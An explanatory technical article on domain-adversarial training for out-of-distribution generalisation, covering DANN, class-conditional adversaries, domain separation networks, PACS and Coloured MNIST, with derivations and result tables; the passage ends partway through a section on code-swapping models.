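# Separating object content from domain factors with adversarial training, and its effect on out-of-distribution generalisation

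## Object content, domain factors and tests on unseen domains

Out-of-distribution generalisation is the ability of a machine-learning model to stay accurate on data that differ systematically from its training data. Models often lack this ability. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) lists typical failures, such as medical systems that are trained on one hospital's data and do badly at other hospitals, and self-driving systems that struggle in unfamiliar light and weather.

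A network trained to recognise dogs in photographs learns features of both dogs and photographs, and its predictions may depend on both. If training could separate object content from domain factors and the network predicted the label from content alone, a change of medium, camera or hospital should reduce accuracy less. Many methods attempt this separation with an adversary, a second network whose training goal opposes that of the first.

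### PACS and the basic terms

PACS, a collection of 9,991 images, shows the problem on a small scale. Li, Yang and colleagues (2017) assembled it from Google Images and three existing image collections for *Deeper, Broader and Artier Domain Generalization*. Its seven classes (dog, elephant, giraffe, guitar, horse, house and person) each appear as photographs, art paintings, cartoons and sketches, whose initials give the dataset its name.

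A domain is a source of data with its own distribution. Each of the four styles in PACS is a domain, as are the scans from one hospital. Content means the factors of an input that determine its label and are assumed to do so in the same way in every domain. For a dog, these might be the muzzle, ears and body proportions. Domain factors, which many papers call nuisance factors, vary with the domain and should not decide the label. Examples are brushwork, flat cartoon colour and the blank paper around a pencil line. Which factors count as content depends on the task, so it cannot be determined from the pixels alone. An archivist who sorts pictures by medium needs the brushwork and can ignore the dog.

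Most of the methods act on the network's intermediate representation of an image. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz write a predictor as $f = w \circ \phi$, where the encoder $\phi$ (which they call a "featurizer") turns an image into a vector of numbers, the representation, and the classifier $w$ computes a label from that vector. The methods aim to give a photographed dog and a sketched dog similar vectors, at least in the part that $w$ uses.

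The standard baseline makes no attempt at this. Empirical risk minimisation, or ERM, pools the training images from all domains, ignores which domain each came from, and looks for the predictor with the lowest average error:

$$\hat{R}(f) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(f(x_i), y_i)$$

Here $x_i$ is an image, $y_i$ its label, and $\ell$ a loss that measures how wrong the prediction is. ERM is a serious baseline. In 2017, Li and colleagues found that a deep network trained this way already beat the earlier purpose-built methods on an older benchmark. Separating object content from domain factors is therefore justified only if it improves on ERM.

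Researchers use leave-one-domain-out testing to measure how a model does on an unseen domain. For example, they train on the 6,062 photos, paintings and cartoons and measure accuracy on the 3,929 sketches. They then hold out each of the other domains in turn and average the four results. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) describes the method as training on PAC and testing on S.

Sketches are the most instructive domain to hold out. They are the most abstract of the four, and Li and colleagues wanted a benchmark whose hard domain was also scarce in the world, because anyone can collect more photographs but a given drawing style may not have enough examples. Within PACS itself, however, sketches are the largest domain. Holding out the photographs is a much weaker test because the networks in these experiments usually start from weights pretrained on ImageNet, a large photo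 collection. Li and colleagues also compared a network trained within a domain with one trained only on the other domains. The average drop in accuracy was 20.2% on PACS and 10.0% on VLCS, an older benchmark of four photo collections.

A test on an unseen domain is only reliable if that domain stays hidden during tuning as well as training. If a researcher chooses the learning rate, the strength of each loss or the moment to stop by looking at accuracy on sketches, the sketches are no longer unseen. Liu, Hu and colleagues (2021), in *Domain Generalization under Conditional and Label Shifts via Variational Bayesian Inference*, followed earlier papers in tuning with sketches as the target domain, then reused those settings for the other three domains. One alternative is leave-one-domain-out cross-validation, whose name is confusingly similar to that of the test itself. With the sketches excluded,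 the researcher holds out photos, paintings and cartoons in turn, trains on the other two, and keeps the settings that do best on average.

The same problem is harder with large pretrained models. OpenAI trained CLIP on captioned images from the web, which very probably included sketches of dogs. To address this leakage, *Domain Generalization in-the-Wild* (2025) tests CLIP on 33 datasets and makes it unlearn some domains first. The survey *CLIP-Powered Domain Generalization and Domain Adaptation* (2025) describes PACS as "near-saturated" for such models. *Bridging Domains through Subspace-Aware Model Merging* (2026) still uses leave-one-domain-out tests, evaluating CLIP on eight datasets, including PACS, with 49 domains in total. PACS remains a clear illustration, but a high PACS score from a model like CLIP is poor evidence that any particular training method works.

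### Domain generalisation and domain adaptation

Domain generalisation means training on several labelled domains and testing on one from which no data were available during training. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) defines the training domains as a strict subset of all possible domains, $\mathcal{E}_{\text{train}} \subsetneq \mathcal{E}_{\text{all}}$, and the goal as one predictor that works on every domain in the larger set. Domain adaptation is easier, because unlabelled data from the test domain are available during training. For example, when sketches are the test domain, an adaptation method may train on all 3,929 of them without labels. The survey *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025) makes the same distinction and also describes transfer learning, which is easier still because labelled test-domain data are available too.

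A generalisation method has no data from the test domain, so it must rely on an assumption about what stays constant across domains. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz stress that nobody can check this assumption in advance. They also reasonably ask why anyone should expect a network to classify cartoons when all its training data are photorealistic.

The distinction matters here because domain-adversarial training began as an adaptation method. Ganin, Ustinova and colleagues (2015), in *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks*, trained an encoder so that a second network, the domain classifier, could not tell training-domain inputs from test-domain inputs. Their justification was a theorem by Shai Ben-David and colleagues, which Sicilia, Zhao and Hwang (2021), in *Domain Adversarial Neural Networks for Domain Generalization*, state in this form:

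$$\mathcal{E}_Q(h) \le \lambda + \mathcal{E}_P(h) + \tfrac{1}{2}\, d(Q, P)$$

$\mathcal{E}_Q(h)$ is the error of a classifier $h$ on the test domain $Q$, and $\mathcal{E}_P(h)$ is its error on the training domain $P$. The distance $d(Q,P)$ measures the difference between the two domains that classifiers in the same family as $h$ can detect. The term $\lambda$ is the combined error on both domains of the best single classifier in that family. If $\lambda$ is small, a method that keeps the training error low and shrinks the distance also keeps the test error low. A researcher who has unlabelled sketches can estimate the distance and train a model to reduce it.

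Without sketches in the training data, the argument fails. The domain classifier can compare only photos, paintings and cartoons with one another, and the distances between those three do not appear in the bound. Sicilia and colleagues conclude that "the motivating argument is lost". They recover part of it with a bound adapted from Isabela Albuquerque and colleagues, which includes the largest distance between any two training domains. This bound also includes the distance from the test domain to the nearest member of a reference set, for example the set of all mixtures of the training domains. The guarantee therefore depends on whether sketches lie close to some mixture of photos, paintings and cartoons, which nobody can measure without data from the test domain.

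When a method has trained on unlabelled sketches, its gain on sketches is weak evidence about methods that had no sketches in training. Careful studies report the two kinds of result separately. *What Do Medical Vision-Language Models Learn in Radiology?* (2026) tested domain-adversarial training and CORAL, a method that matches the means and covariances of features across domains. Both had access to unlabelled target-domain features, so the paper reported the results as adaptation rather than pure domain generalisation.

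### Three ways for test data to differ

"Unseen domain" can refer to several different problems. Wiles, Gowal and colleagues (2021) separate them in *A Fine-Grained Analysis on Distribution Shift*, using a toy dataset of ellipses, hearts and squares coloured red, green or blue. The task is to name the shape, so shape is the content and colour is the domain factor. Wiles and colleagues assume that the mix of colours and shapes can change but the process that turns "red heart" into an image does not. All nine combinations are equally common in the test data, and the training data can differ from this in three ways.

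If the training set consists mostly of blue ellipses and red hearts, colour predicts shape, and a network may learn colour because it is easier. The link between colour and shape is a spurious correlation, meaning a link between a domain factor and the label that holds in training but fails at test time. A network that relies on colour will classify a red ellipse in the test set as a heart.

In a different training set, colour and shape are unrelated, but only a handful of shapes are red. Wiles and colleagues call this low-data drift, where some value $v$ of the factor $a$ is much rarer in training than in testing, $p_{\text{train}}(a = v) \ll p_{\text{test}}(a = v)$. The network has no misleading link between colour and shape to learn, but it gets very little training on red shapes.

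Finally, in unseen data shift, the training set contains no red at all, so that $p_{\text{train}}(a = v) = 0$ while $p_{\text{test}}(a = v) > 0$. Wiles and colleagues also require the training set to include at least two other values of the factor. A network trained on green and blue shapes has a chance to learn that colour is irrelevant, which it could not learn from blue shapes alone.

Separation suits some of these shifts better than others. If a model relies on a spurious correlation with colour, removing colour from the representation removes the shortcut. Generalising to an unseen colour is harder. An encoder can fully satisfy the training loss by giving green hearts and blue hearts the same vector, but nothing in that loss fixes the vector for a red heart. Whether the invariance extends to red depends on how the network extrapolates, and removing information about the training colours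 does not guarantee that it will.

Hiding the sketches in PACS is a case of unseen data shift, with drawing style as the factor. But real datasets rarely show one kind of shift in pure form. Liu and colleagues counted the images in each class and domain, and the mix is strikingly uneven (the totals are sums of their counts):

| Domain | Dog | Elephant | Giraffe | Guitar | Horse | House | Person | Total |
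|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photo | 189 | 202 | 182 | 186 | 199 | 280 | 432 | 1,670 |
| Art painting | 379 | 255 | 285 | 184 | 201 | 295 | 449 | 2,048 |
| Cartoon | 389 | 457 | 346 | 135 | 324 | 288 | 405 | 2,344 |
| Sketch | 772 | 740 | 753 | 608 | 816 | 80 | 160 | 3,929 |

Houses make up 17% of the photos and 2% of the sketches, and people make up 26% of the photos and 4% of the sketches. This difference in class frequencies between domains is called label shift. Even a perfect representation of content, with no trace of style, would be distributed differently for sketches than for photos because the sketches contain so few houses. A method that forces the representation to have the same distribution in every domain would therefore have to damage the content.

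### Two meanings of "adversarial"

The adversaries in this field descend from, or closely resemble, the generative adversarial network, or GAN, which Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014) introduced in *Generative Adversarial Nets*. A GAN consists of two networks. The generator $G$ turns random noise $z$ into an image, and the discriminator $D$ outputs the probability that an image came from the real training data. Training alternates between them, with steps that make $D$ better at telling real images from generated ones and steps that change $G$ so that $D$ makes more mistakes:

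$$\min_G \max_D \; \mathbb{E}_{x}[\log D(x)] + \mathbb{E}_{z}[\log(1 - D(G(z)))]$$

Goodfellow and colleagues compare the generator $G$ and discriminator $D$ to counterfeiters and police, each improving because of the other. They prove that with unlimited capacity the game has a single optimum, at which the generated images have exactly the distribution of the real ones and $D$ outputs ½ for everything. In practice, $G$ can collapse to producing a narrow range of images if it gets too many updates while $D$ stays fixed. A classifier can also measure the difference between domains, because if no classifier can tell two sets of data apart, their distributions match. Ganin and colleagues note the similarity between GANs and their own method, which applies this test to representations from two domains instead of to real and generated images.

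"Adversarial training" has another, probably more common, meaning that has nothing to do with domains. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, train a classifier on inputs deliberately perturbed to cause errors:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x + \delta, y)\right]$$

For every image $x$, the inner step searches a set $S$ of tiny changes for the $\delta$ that raises the loss $L$ most, and the outer step adjusts the network's parameters $\theta$ so that it still classifies the altered image correctly. The adversary is this search over pixel changes, and the method uses no second network or domain labels. The goal is to make the network resistant to attack.

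Training on perturbed inputs and training against a domain discriminator can be combined in one system, which is one reason people confuse them. Fujii, Kera and Kawamoto (2021), in *Adversarially Trained Object Detector for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, trained an object detector on perturbed photographs and tested it on artistic images. Mean average precision, a standard score for detectors, rose by up to 7.7% over ordinary training. When they added a domain discriminator, trained with unlabelled artistic images, the gain reached 11.8%. On small shifts such as a change of weather, their method made the detector worse. Training on perturbed inputs can evidently help across domains, but it is not explicitly designed to separate domain factors from content, so its successes are little evidence about methods that are. The subject here is training against a domain classifier or discriminator.

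### The hypothesis in two links

Ganin and colleagues wanted features that are useful for predicting the label and the same across domains, so that domain shift would no longer make the classifier less accurate. This aim, like most later work on separating object content from domain factors, rests on two claims.

One claim is that the method separates the factors. After training, the representation, or the part of it that the classifier uses, should carry content and no domain factors. Wiles and colleagues write the ideal for a representation $z$ and a domain factor $a$ as statistical independence, $p(a, z) = p(a)\,p(z)$, which means that $z$ gives no information about $a$ (the colour, for example). Low accuracy for the domain classifier during training suggests independence but does not establish it, since a different classifier might still find the colour.

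The other claim is that a classifier with a separated representation beats ERM on a domain it never trained on. In a disentangled representation, each factor of variation has its own part of the vector, and Wiles and colleagues describe the literature's expectation that models which achieve this should "generalise effortlessly to unseen data". On PACS, this would mean that an encoder which represents photographed, painted and cartoon dogs alike also represents sketched dogs that way, without discarding information the classifier needs.

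Separation and better accuracy on an unseen domain can each occur without the other. Training may remove all domain information from the representation of the three training styles while accuracy on sketches falls. Accuracy on sketches may also rise while the representation still encodes much of the style, because the additional loss reduced overfitting in general or because the new method was tuned more carefully than the baseline. Papers most often report a higher score on sketches as evidence, but that score cannot establish that separation occurred or that it caused the improvement.

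## Removing domain information with an adversarial classifier

The most direct way to remove domain factors from a representation is to train a classifier to detect the domain, then change the encoder until that classifier fails. *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation by Backpropagation* (Ganin and Lempitsky, 2014) introduced the standard way of doing this, which Ganin and colleagues developed into the domain-adversarial neural network (DANN).

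### Three networks and one objective

DANN adds a domain classifier $D$ to an ordinary image classifier with encoder $\phi$ and label classifier $w$. $D$ predicts which domain an image came from, using the encoder's vector for that image.

In the original adaptation setting there are two domains, a labelled training domain $S$ and an unlabelled test domain $T$. Half of each training batch of 128 images comes from each. The 64 labelled images pass through $\phi$ and $w$ and produce a label loss $L_y$. All 128 pass through $\phi$ and $D$ and produce a domain loss $L_d$. The domain loss needs no class labels, because the researcher already knows which collection each image came from. Training looks for a saddle point of

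$$\min_{\phi,\,w}\;\max_{D}\;\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i \in S} L_y\big(w(\phi(x_i)), y_i\big) \;-\; \alpha\left[\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i \in S} L_d\big(D(\phi(x_i)), d_i\big) + \frac{1}{n'}\sum_{i \in T} L_d\big(D(\phi(x_i)), d_i\big)\right]$$

where $d_i$ is the domain of image $i$, and $n$ and $n'$ are the numbers of images from the two domains. The trade-off weight $\alpha$ sets how much the domain term counts. (Most papers write it as $\lambda$, which Ben-David's bound uses for something else.) Because the domain loss has a minus sign, maximising over $D$ makes the domain classifier as accurate as possible, while minimising over $\phi$ makes its loss as large as possible. The encoder also has to keep the label loss low, so it cannot simply map every image to the same vector. With $\alpha = 0$ this is ordinary training.

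### The gradient reversal layer

Standard software trains a network by gradient descent, which moves every parameter a small step in the direction that lowers one shared loss. In DANN, however, the encoder must raise the domain loss while the domain classifier lowers it. If the domain loss were simply added to the label loss, the encoder would learn to make the domains easier to tell apart.

Ganin and Lempitsky solved this with a gradient reversal layer between $\phi$ and $D$. When the network processes an image, the layer passes the vector on unchanged. When the gradient travels back, the layer multiplies it by $-\alpha$. It has no trainable parameters. With learning rate $\mu$, the three updates are

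$$\theta_\phi \leftarrow \theta_\phi - \mu\left(\frac{\partial L_y}{\partial \theta_\phi} - \alpha\frac{\partial L_d}{\partial \theta_\phi}\right), \qquad \theta_w \leftarrow \theta_w - \mu\frac{\partial L_y}{\partial \theta_w}, \qquad \theta_D \leftarrow \theta_D - \mu\frac{\partial L_d}{\partial \theta_D}$$

Suppose one feature in the vector measures how much blank paper surrounds the object. That feature helps $D$ recognise sketches, so the gradient of the domain loss would normally strengthen it, but the reversed gradient weakens it. If the feature also helps $w$ recognise guitars, the label gradient strengthens it, and $\alpha$ determines which effect is larger.

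### What an ideal domain classifier outputs

Li, Tian and colleagues (2018), in *Deep Domain Generalization via Conditional Invariant Adversarial Networks*, worked out the optimum for any number $C$ of domains, extending the result for GANs. If the encoder is fixed and $P_m(z)$ is the density of the vector $z$ in domain $m$, the best possible domain classifier gives domain $m$ the probability

$$D^*_m(z) = \frac{P_m(z)}{\sum_{k=1}^{C} P_k(z)}$$

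When the encoder's features have the same distribution in every domain, the ideal classifier gives each of the $C$ domains probability $1/C$, for example one third each for photos, paintings and cartoons. Its loss is then $\log C$. The encoder provably reaches its optimum only when all $C$ distributions coincide. The proof assumes an ideal classifier, but a real one can output $1/C$ for every domain even when the distributions differ, because it is too small or has had too little training.

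Ganin and colleagues turn the classifier's error $\epsilon$ into a distance between two domains, $2(1 - 2\epsilon)$. The distance is 0 when the classifier does no better than chance and 2 when it makes no mistakes.

### Why training can be unstable

Unlike ordinary training, adversarial training updates one set of parameters to decrease a loss and another to increase it, so it can fail to converge. For example, if one player chooses a number $a$ to minimise the product $ab$ while the other chooses $b$ to maximise it, the saddle point is $a = b = 0$. If both take gradient steps of size $\mu$ at once, $a$ becomes $a - \mu b$ and $b$ becomes $b + \mu a$. Each step then multiplies $a^2 + b^2$ by $1 + \mu^2$, so the players spiral away from the saddle point. Real networks are more complicated and often do converge, but reversing a gradient does not guarantee it.

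The size of the gradient also causes problems. Early in training, the domains may look so different that $D$ classifies every image correctly with high confidence. The loss is then nearly flat, and almost no gradient reaches the encoder. Ganin and Lempitsky tried a remedy from GAN training, in which the encoder minimises the domain loss with the domain labels swapped. This should give stronger gradients early on, but they saw no significant improvement. Outliers can also produce a very large gradient. *Domain-adversarial training of multi-speaker TTS* (2020), a paper on speech synthesis, reports that earlier work limited this gradient to a maximum size.

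An untrained domain classifier gives the encoder noisy gradients. Ganin and colleagues therefore gradually raise the weight on the domain classifier's gradient in the encoder's update, using $\alpha_p = 2/(1 + e^{-10p}) - 1$, where $p$ runs from 0 to 1 over training. The weight is 0 at the start, 0.46 a tenth of the way through and 0.99 at the halfway point. The domain classifier's own updates keep full weight throughout, so that it learns as fast as the label classifier.

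Wilson and Cook (2018), in *A Survey of Unsupervised Deep Domain Adaptation*, write that adversarial adaptation methods that generate no images do not typically need the many tricks used to stabilise GANs. That seems right for DANN on small image tasks, where it needed little besides the schedule.

### Results when unlabelled test data are available

The original experiments were adaptation experiments, mostly on digits and road signs. MNIST is a collection of handwritten digits, MNIST-M is the same digits blended into colour photographs, SVHN contains photographed house numbers, and GTSRB contains photographed traffic signs. Ganin and colleagues reported these accuracies:

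| Training domain → test domain | No adaptation | DANN | Trained on labelled test domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST → MNIST-M | 52.3% | 76.7% | 96.0% |
| Synthetic digits → SVHN | 86.7% | 91.1% | 92.2% |
| SVHN → MNIST | 54.9% | 73.9% | 99.4% |
| Synthetic signs → GTSRB | 79.0% | 88.7% | 99.8% |

These were large gains for 2015. However, DANN did not improve on the unadapted network's accuracy of roughly 25% when adapting from MNIST to SVHN. Ganin and colleagues think this was probably because the features of the network trained on MNIST strongly separated the two domains. On Amazon product reviews, a small network learned to predict sentiment in one product category and was tested on another. DANN beat the same network without the adversary on nine of twelve category pairs, but never by more than 2.2 percentage points.

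Two results from the same experiments complicate the idea that networks adapt better because their features make the domains indistinguishable. The marginalised stacked denoising autoencoder, an older method that learns features by reconstructing inputs from corrupted copies, clearly helped on the reviews even though its features made the domains easier to tell apart than the raw data did. On a small office-objects dataset, accuracy on the test domain fell late in training, and fell much more without the domain classifier. Ganin and colleagues concluded that their method also acts as a regulariser, which reduces overfitting. Some of the gain may come from that effect.

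### Aligning the training domains with each other

To use DANN for domain generalisation, researchers give the domain classifier one output for each training domain and average both losses over all training images. Sicilia and colleagues call this source-source DANN, in contrast to the original source-target version. When sketches are the held-out domain in PACS, the adversary can push the encoder to discard brushwork and flat colour, because these distinguish the training domains. But no gradient depends on how the encoder represents sketches, so any alignment with the test domain is a side effect.

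Haoliang Li and colleagues proposed the adversarial autoencoder MMD-AAE in *Domain Generalization with Adversarial Feature Learning* (2018) to control this side effect. An autoencoder compresses an input into a code and reconstructs the input from it. MMD-AAE aligns the codes of the training domains with a statistical distance, the maximum mean discrepancy, so it needs no domain classifier. Its adversary instead compares the codes with random samples from a fixed distribution, the prior, and the encoder learns to make the two indistinguishable. Codes that fit a simple, general distribution were meant to be less specific to the training domains. The paper reported better accuracy than earlier methods on several vision tasks. However, the losses cover only training images, so they don't ensure that the codes of images from an unseen domain, such as sketches, follow the prior. Even if those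 codes do, the losses don't ensure that a sketched dog is placed near the other dogs.

In Li, Tian and colleagues' experiments with rotated MNIST digits, accuracy depended heavily on where the unseen domain lay. The domains were rotations of 0°, 30°, 60° and 90°. Pooled training reached 93.4% and 94.5% when they held out 30° and 60°, which lie between training angles, but only 75.4% and 79.6% when they held out 0° and 90°. Their full adversarial method added 1.2 to 1.4 points at the two middle angles and 3.0 to 4.4 points at the two end angles, where accuracy still stayed far below the rest.

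### Marginal and class-conditional invariance

A single domain classifier enforces marginal invariance, meaning that the representation has the same distribution in every training domain. This conflicts with preserving content under label shift, when class proportions differ between domains. In PACS, for example, guitars make up 11.1% of the photos, 9.0% of the paintings and 5.8% of the cartoons. Suppose an encoder has already removed all style information and gives every guitar the same vector. For that vector, the ideal domain classifier outputs 43% photo, 35% painting and 22% cartoon, because guitars are more common among the photos. The domain loss is then below its maximum, so the reversed gradient keeps changing the encoder even though it has no style left to remove.

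Xie, Dai and colleagues (2017) describe this conflict in general terms in *Controllable Invariance through Adversarial Feature Learning*. At the optimum of their game, the encoder minimises $H(y \mid z) - \gamma H(s \mid z)$, where $H$ is entropy, a measure of uncertainty, $s$ is the domain factor and $\gamma$ is the trade-off weight. They argue that if $s$ and the label are unrelated, the encoder can optimise both terms at once, which they call a "win-win equilibrium". If $s$ and the label are related, the terms conflict and $\gamma$ determines the trade-off.

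Their encoder also receives $s$ as an input, so it can, for example, brighten a picture labelled as dark. On photographs of 38 faces under five lighting conditions, a separate classifier identified the lighting with 96% accuracy from the pixels but only 57% from the representation. The person was identified from the representation with 89% accuracy. An earlier method also reduced lighting accuracy to 57% but identified the person only 85% of the time, so the four-point gain cannot come from removing more lighting information. Every lighting condition appeared in training. An image from an unseen domain, such as a sketch, has no trained value of $s$ to feed in, so the method does not carry over directly to domain generalisation.

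Class-conditional invariance avoids the problem with guitars by comparing domains only within a class. For every class $y$ and every pair of training domains $i$ and $j$, it requires

$$P_i(\phi(x) \mid y) = P_j(\phi(x) \mid y)$$

instead of $P_i(\phi(x)) = P_j(\phi(x))$. Domain generalisation has an advantage here over adaptation, because every training image has a class label. Li, Tian and colleagues used one domain classifier per class, seven for PACS. The ideal output for a guitar is now one third for each domain, however rare guitar cartoons are. Later papers usually call the method CDANN, for class-conditional DANN.

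Small classes cause a practical difficulty. PACS has only 135 guitar cartoons, and a domain classifier that sees so few images can easily overfit. Li, Tian and colleagues therefore added one more domain classifier for all classes together and weighted the images so that each class counts equally within each domain. A guitar cartoon gets the weight $2344/(7 \times 135) \approx 2.5$, and a photographed person gets about 0.55. Their accuracies on PACS, with AlexNet, an early image network, were:

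| Held-out domain | Pooled training | One marginal adversary | One adversary per class | Per class plus weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photo | 78.0% | 80.4% | 80.7% | 78.7% |
| Art painting | 57.6% | 60.8% | 62.3% | 62.7% |
| Cartoon | 67.0% | 68.6% | 69.6% | 69.7% |
| Sketch | 58.5% | 60.8% | 64.5% | 64.5% |
| Average | 65.3% | 67.6% | 69.3% | 68.9% |

The class-conditional adversaries did best on the sketches, where the class proportions differ most. The weighted classifier did not improve results on average. The figures have no error bars, and on PACS every training-domain image went into training, which left none for tuning. When Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz compared such methods with ERM under equal tuning in 2020, neither kind of adversary was clearly better than ERM.

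Li, Gong and colleagues (2018) note in *Domain Generalization via Conditional Invariant Representations* that even perfect class-conditional invariance makes the joint distribution of representation and label the same across domains only if the class proportions do not change between training and test.

### Coloured MNIST

Marginal invariance can also fail without label shift. In Coloured MNIST, which Martin Arjovsky and colleagues introduced in *Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019), the classes are balanced in every domain, yet marginal invariance selects the wrong feature.

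The task has two classes, digits 0–4 and digits 5–9, and this grouping is called the shape. Flipping 25% of the labels at random makes shape agree with the label 75% of the time in every domain. Each digit is then coloured red or green to agree with the final label in 90% of cases in the first training domain, 80% in the second and 10% in the test domain. Shape is the content and colour is the domain factor, whose spurious correlation with the label is stronger than shape's real one during training.

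Consider an encoder that keeps only colour. Half the images are red and half are green in both training domains, so the representation is marginally invariant. An encoder that keeps only shape also passes, since the two groups of digits are about equally common everywhere. An encoder that keeps both does not. Colour and shape agree with each other when both match the label or neither does, which happens in

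$$0.75 \times 0.9 + 0.25 \times 0.1 = 70\%$$

of the images in the first domain and

$$0.75 \times 0.8 + 0.25 \times 0.2 = 65\%$$

in the second. A domain classifier that sees the pair can exploit this difference. Marginal invariance therefore forces a choice between colour and shape, and the label loss settles it. Colour predicts the label with 85% accuracy on average in training and shape with 75%, so the encoder keeps colour, which is right 10% of the time at test.

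Among images with the same label, the colour matches the label 90% of the time in one training domain and 80% in the other, so a class-conditional adversary can tell the domains apart by colour. The shape matches the label 75% of the time in both domains. Training against this adversary therefore removes colour from the representation and keeps shape, which gives 75% accuracy in training and at test.

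| Representation keeps | Marginally invariant in training? | Class-conditionally invariant in training? | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | Yes | No (90% and 80%) | 85% | 10% |
| Shape | Yes | Yes | 75% | 75% |
| Both | No (70% and 65%) | No | 85% | 10% |

This example also limits the "win-win" claim of Xie and colleagues. Although domain and label are unrelated here, a marginally invariant representation has to give up either colour or shape. Both carry information about the label in the training data, so the two terms still compete.

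The derivation treats invariance as a strict rule, whereas DANN and CDANN only add a penalty with weight $\alpha$, and in this example the penalty is weak. Both losses are averages over all training images, with natural logarithms. Compared with keeping colour alone, keeping both colour and shape lowers the label loss from 0.423 to 0.354, but lowers the ideal domain classifier's loss only from 0.6931 to 0.6917. With a marginal adversary, dropping shape therefore improves the overall objective only if $\alpha$ exceeds about 48. With a class-conditional adversary, dropping colour raises the label loss from 0.354 to 0.562 and the domain loss by only 0.010, so $\alpha$ must exceed about 21. The schedule of Ganin and colleagues stops at 1, so even the class-conditional encoder minimises its objective by keeping both features. The label classifier then follows colour whenever the two disagree,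 because colour is right in 65% of those training images, and test accuracy is 10% again.

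## Two-code models that separate content from domain factors

A domain-adversarial encoder outputs a single vector, so it can only remove domain factors. A two-code model stores them in a second vector. Its encoder outputs a content code $z_c$ and a domain code $z_d$, a decoder reconstructs the input from both, and the label classifier usually takes only $z_c$ as input. Another loss penalises overlap between the codes. To reconstruct a sketch, the decoder needs information about its pencil lines. The design assumes that the encoder will put this information in $z_d$, because the other losses penalise keeping it in $z_c$.

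Bousmalis, Trigeorgis and colleagues (2016), in *Domain Separation Networks*, argued that alignment alone leaves the shared vector open to contamination by noise that happens to correlate with the content. Their model, DSN, has one encoder for $z_c$ that all domains share and a private encoder for $z_d$ in each domain. Its objective has four terms, which later models mostly vary or replace:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{task}} + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{recon}} + \beta\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{difference}} + \gamma\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{similarity}}$$

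### One dog photo and one house sketch

Suppose the training domains are photos and sketches, and a batch contains one photo of a dog and one sketch of a house. The task loss is the ordinary label loss, which trains the classifier to output "dog" from the photo's content code and "house" from the sketch's. In DSN's original setting, domain adaptation, the sketch would have no label and would not contribute to this loss.

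The similarity loss aligns the content codes of the photo and the sketch. In the version that worked best, it is DANN's adversarial loss.

For the reconstruction loss, DSN adds the two codes of an image and decodes the sum. The photo's codes should give back the dog photo, and the sketch's codes the house sketch. For an image with $k$ pixels, the error is

$$\frac{1}{k}\lVert x - \hat{x}\rVert^2 - \frac{1}{k^2}\Big(\sum_{j}(x_j - \hat{x}_j)\Big)^2$$

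If the reconstructed image of the dog is too dark by 0.1 at every pixel, both terms equal 0.01 and the loss is zero. The decoder can therefore learn to reproduce shapes without having to match overall brightness.

The difference loss is $\lVert H_c^\top H_d\rVert_F^2$, computed separately for each domain, where the rows of $H_c$ and $H_d$ are the content and domain codes of that domain's images. Each entry of the product is the sum, over all these images, of one content coordinate times one domain coordinate. If both codes of the photos had a coordinate that is large for furry animals, the dog photo would add a large positive number to the corresponding entry, and the gradient would weaken one of the two coordinates. But a zero loss rules out only linear overlap. For example, if a content coordinate takes the values −1, 0 and 1 equally often and a domain coordinate is its square, their products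 sum to zero, although the content coordinate completely determines the domain coordinate.

Unlike DSN, some models also swap codes, decoding the content code of one image with the domain code of the other. Combining the dog photo's content code with the house sketch's domain code should give a sketch of a dog. The table shows what a perfect decoder would return for each combination, both when the codes are separate and when one of them holds the whole image.

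| Content code from | Domain code from | Codes are separate | Domain code holds everything | Content code holds everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog photo | Dog photo | Dog photo | Dog photo | Dog photo |
| House sketch | House sketch | House sketch | House sketch | House sketch |
| Dog photo | House sketch | Sketched dog | House sketch | Dog photo |
| House sketch | Dog photo | Photographed house | Dog photo | House sketch |

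The first two rows are identical in all three cases, so the reconstruction loss cannot detect either failure. Only the swapped rows differ, and the training set contains no correct outputs to compare them with.

### What the second code added in DSN

Bousmalis and colleagues tested DSN on the adaptation tasks that Ganin and colleagues had used for DANN, with small convolutional networks based on theirs. They also trained the model without the difference loss:

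| Training domain → test domain | No adaptation | DANN | DSN without difference loss | DSN | Trained on labelled test domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST → MNIST-M | 56.6% | 77.4% | 80.3% | 83.2% | 98.7% |
| Synthetic digits → SVHN | 86.7% | 90.3% | 89.2% | 91.2% | 92.4% |
| SVHN → MNIST | 59.2% | 70.7% | 80.5% | 82.7% | 99.5% |
| Synthetic signs → GTSRB | 85.1% | 92.9% | 91.9% | 93.1% | 99.8% |

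DSN beat DANN on every task, but the difference loss, which is meant to separate the codes, does not explain most of the largest gain. On SVHN → MNIST, DSN was 12 points ahead of DANN, and almost 10 points ahead without the difference loss. On synthetic digits and signs, DSN without this loss did worse than DANN. Replacing the reconstruction error with ordinary squared error lowered accuracy by 0.9 to 3.3 points, about as much as dropping the difference loss (1.1 to 3.0). The decoder may have helped mainly as a regulariser, but Bousmalis and colleagues did not report a run without any decoder, which would have tested this.

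All methods in the comparison also used labels from the test domain for tuning, 1,000 in each digit task. The comparison is fair, but the accuracies are higher than a researcher could expect without those labels.

### Training on swaps

Mathieu, Zhao and colleagues (2016), in *Disentangling factors of variation in deep representations using adversarial training*, trained on swapped codes and needed only class labels. One of their codes describes whatever the label names. The other describes everything else, so drawing style shares it with pose and position. This second code is random, as in a variational autoencoder (VAE), a model whose encoder outputs a mean and a variance and whose decoder receives a sample from that distribution. With $z_c$ for the class code and $z_d$ for the rest, the loss is

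$$\mathbb{E}_{q(z_d \mid x, z_c)}\big[-\log p(x \mid z_d, z_c)\big] + \mathrm{KL}\big(q(z_d \mid x, z_c)\,\Vert\, \mathcal{N}(0, I)\big) + \lambda L_{\text{gan}}$$

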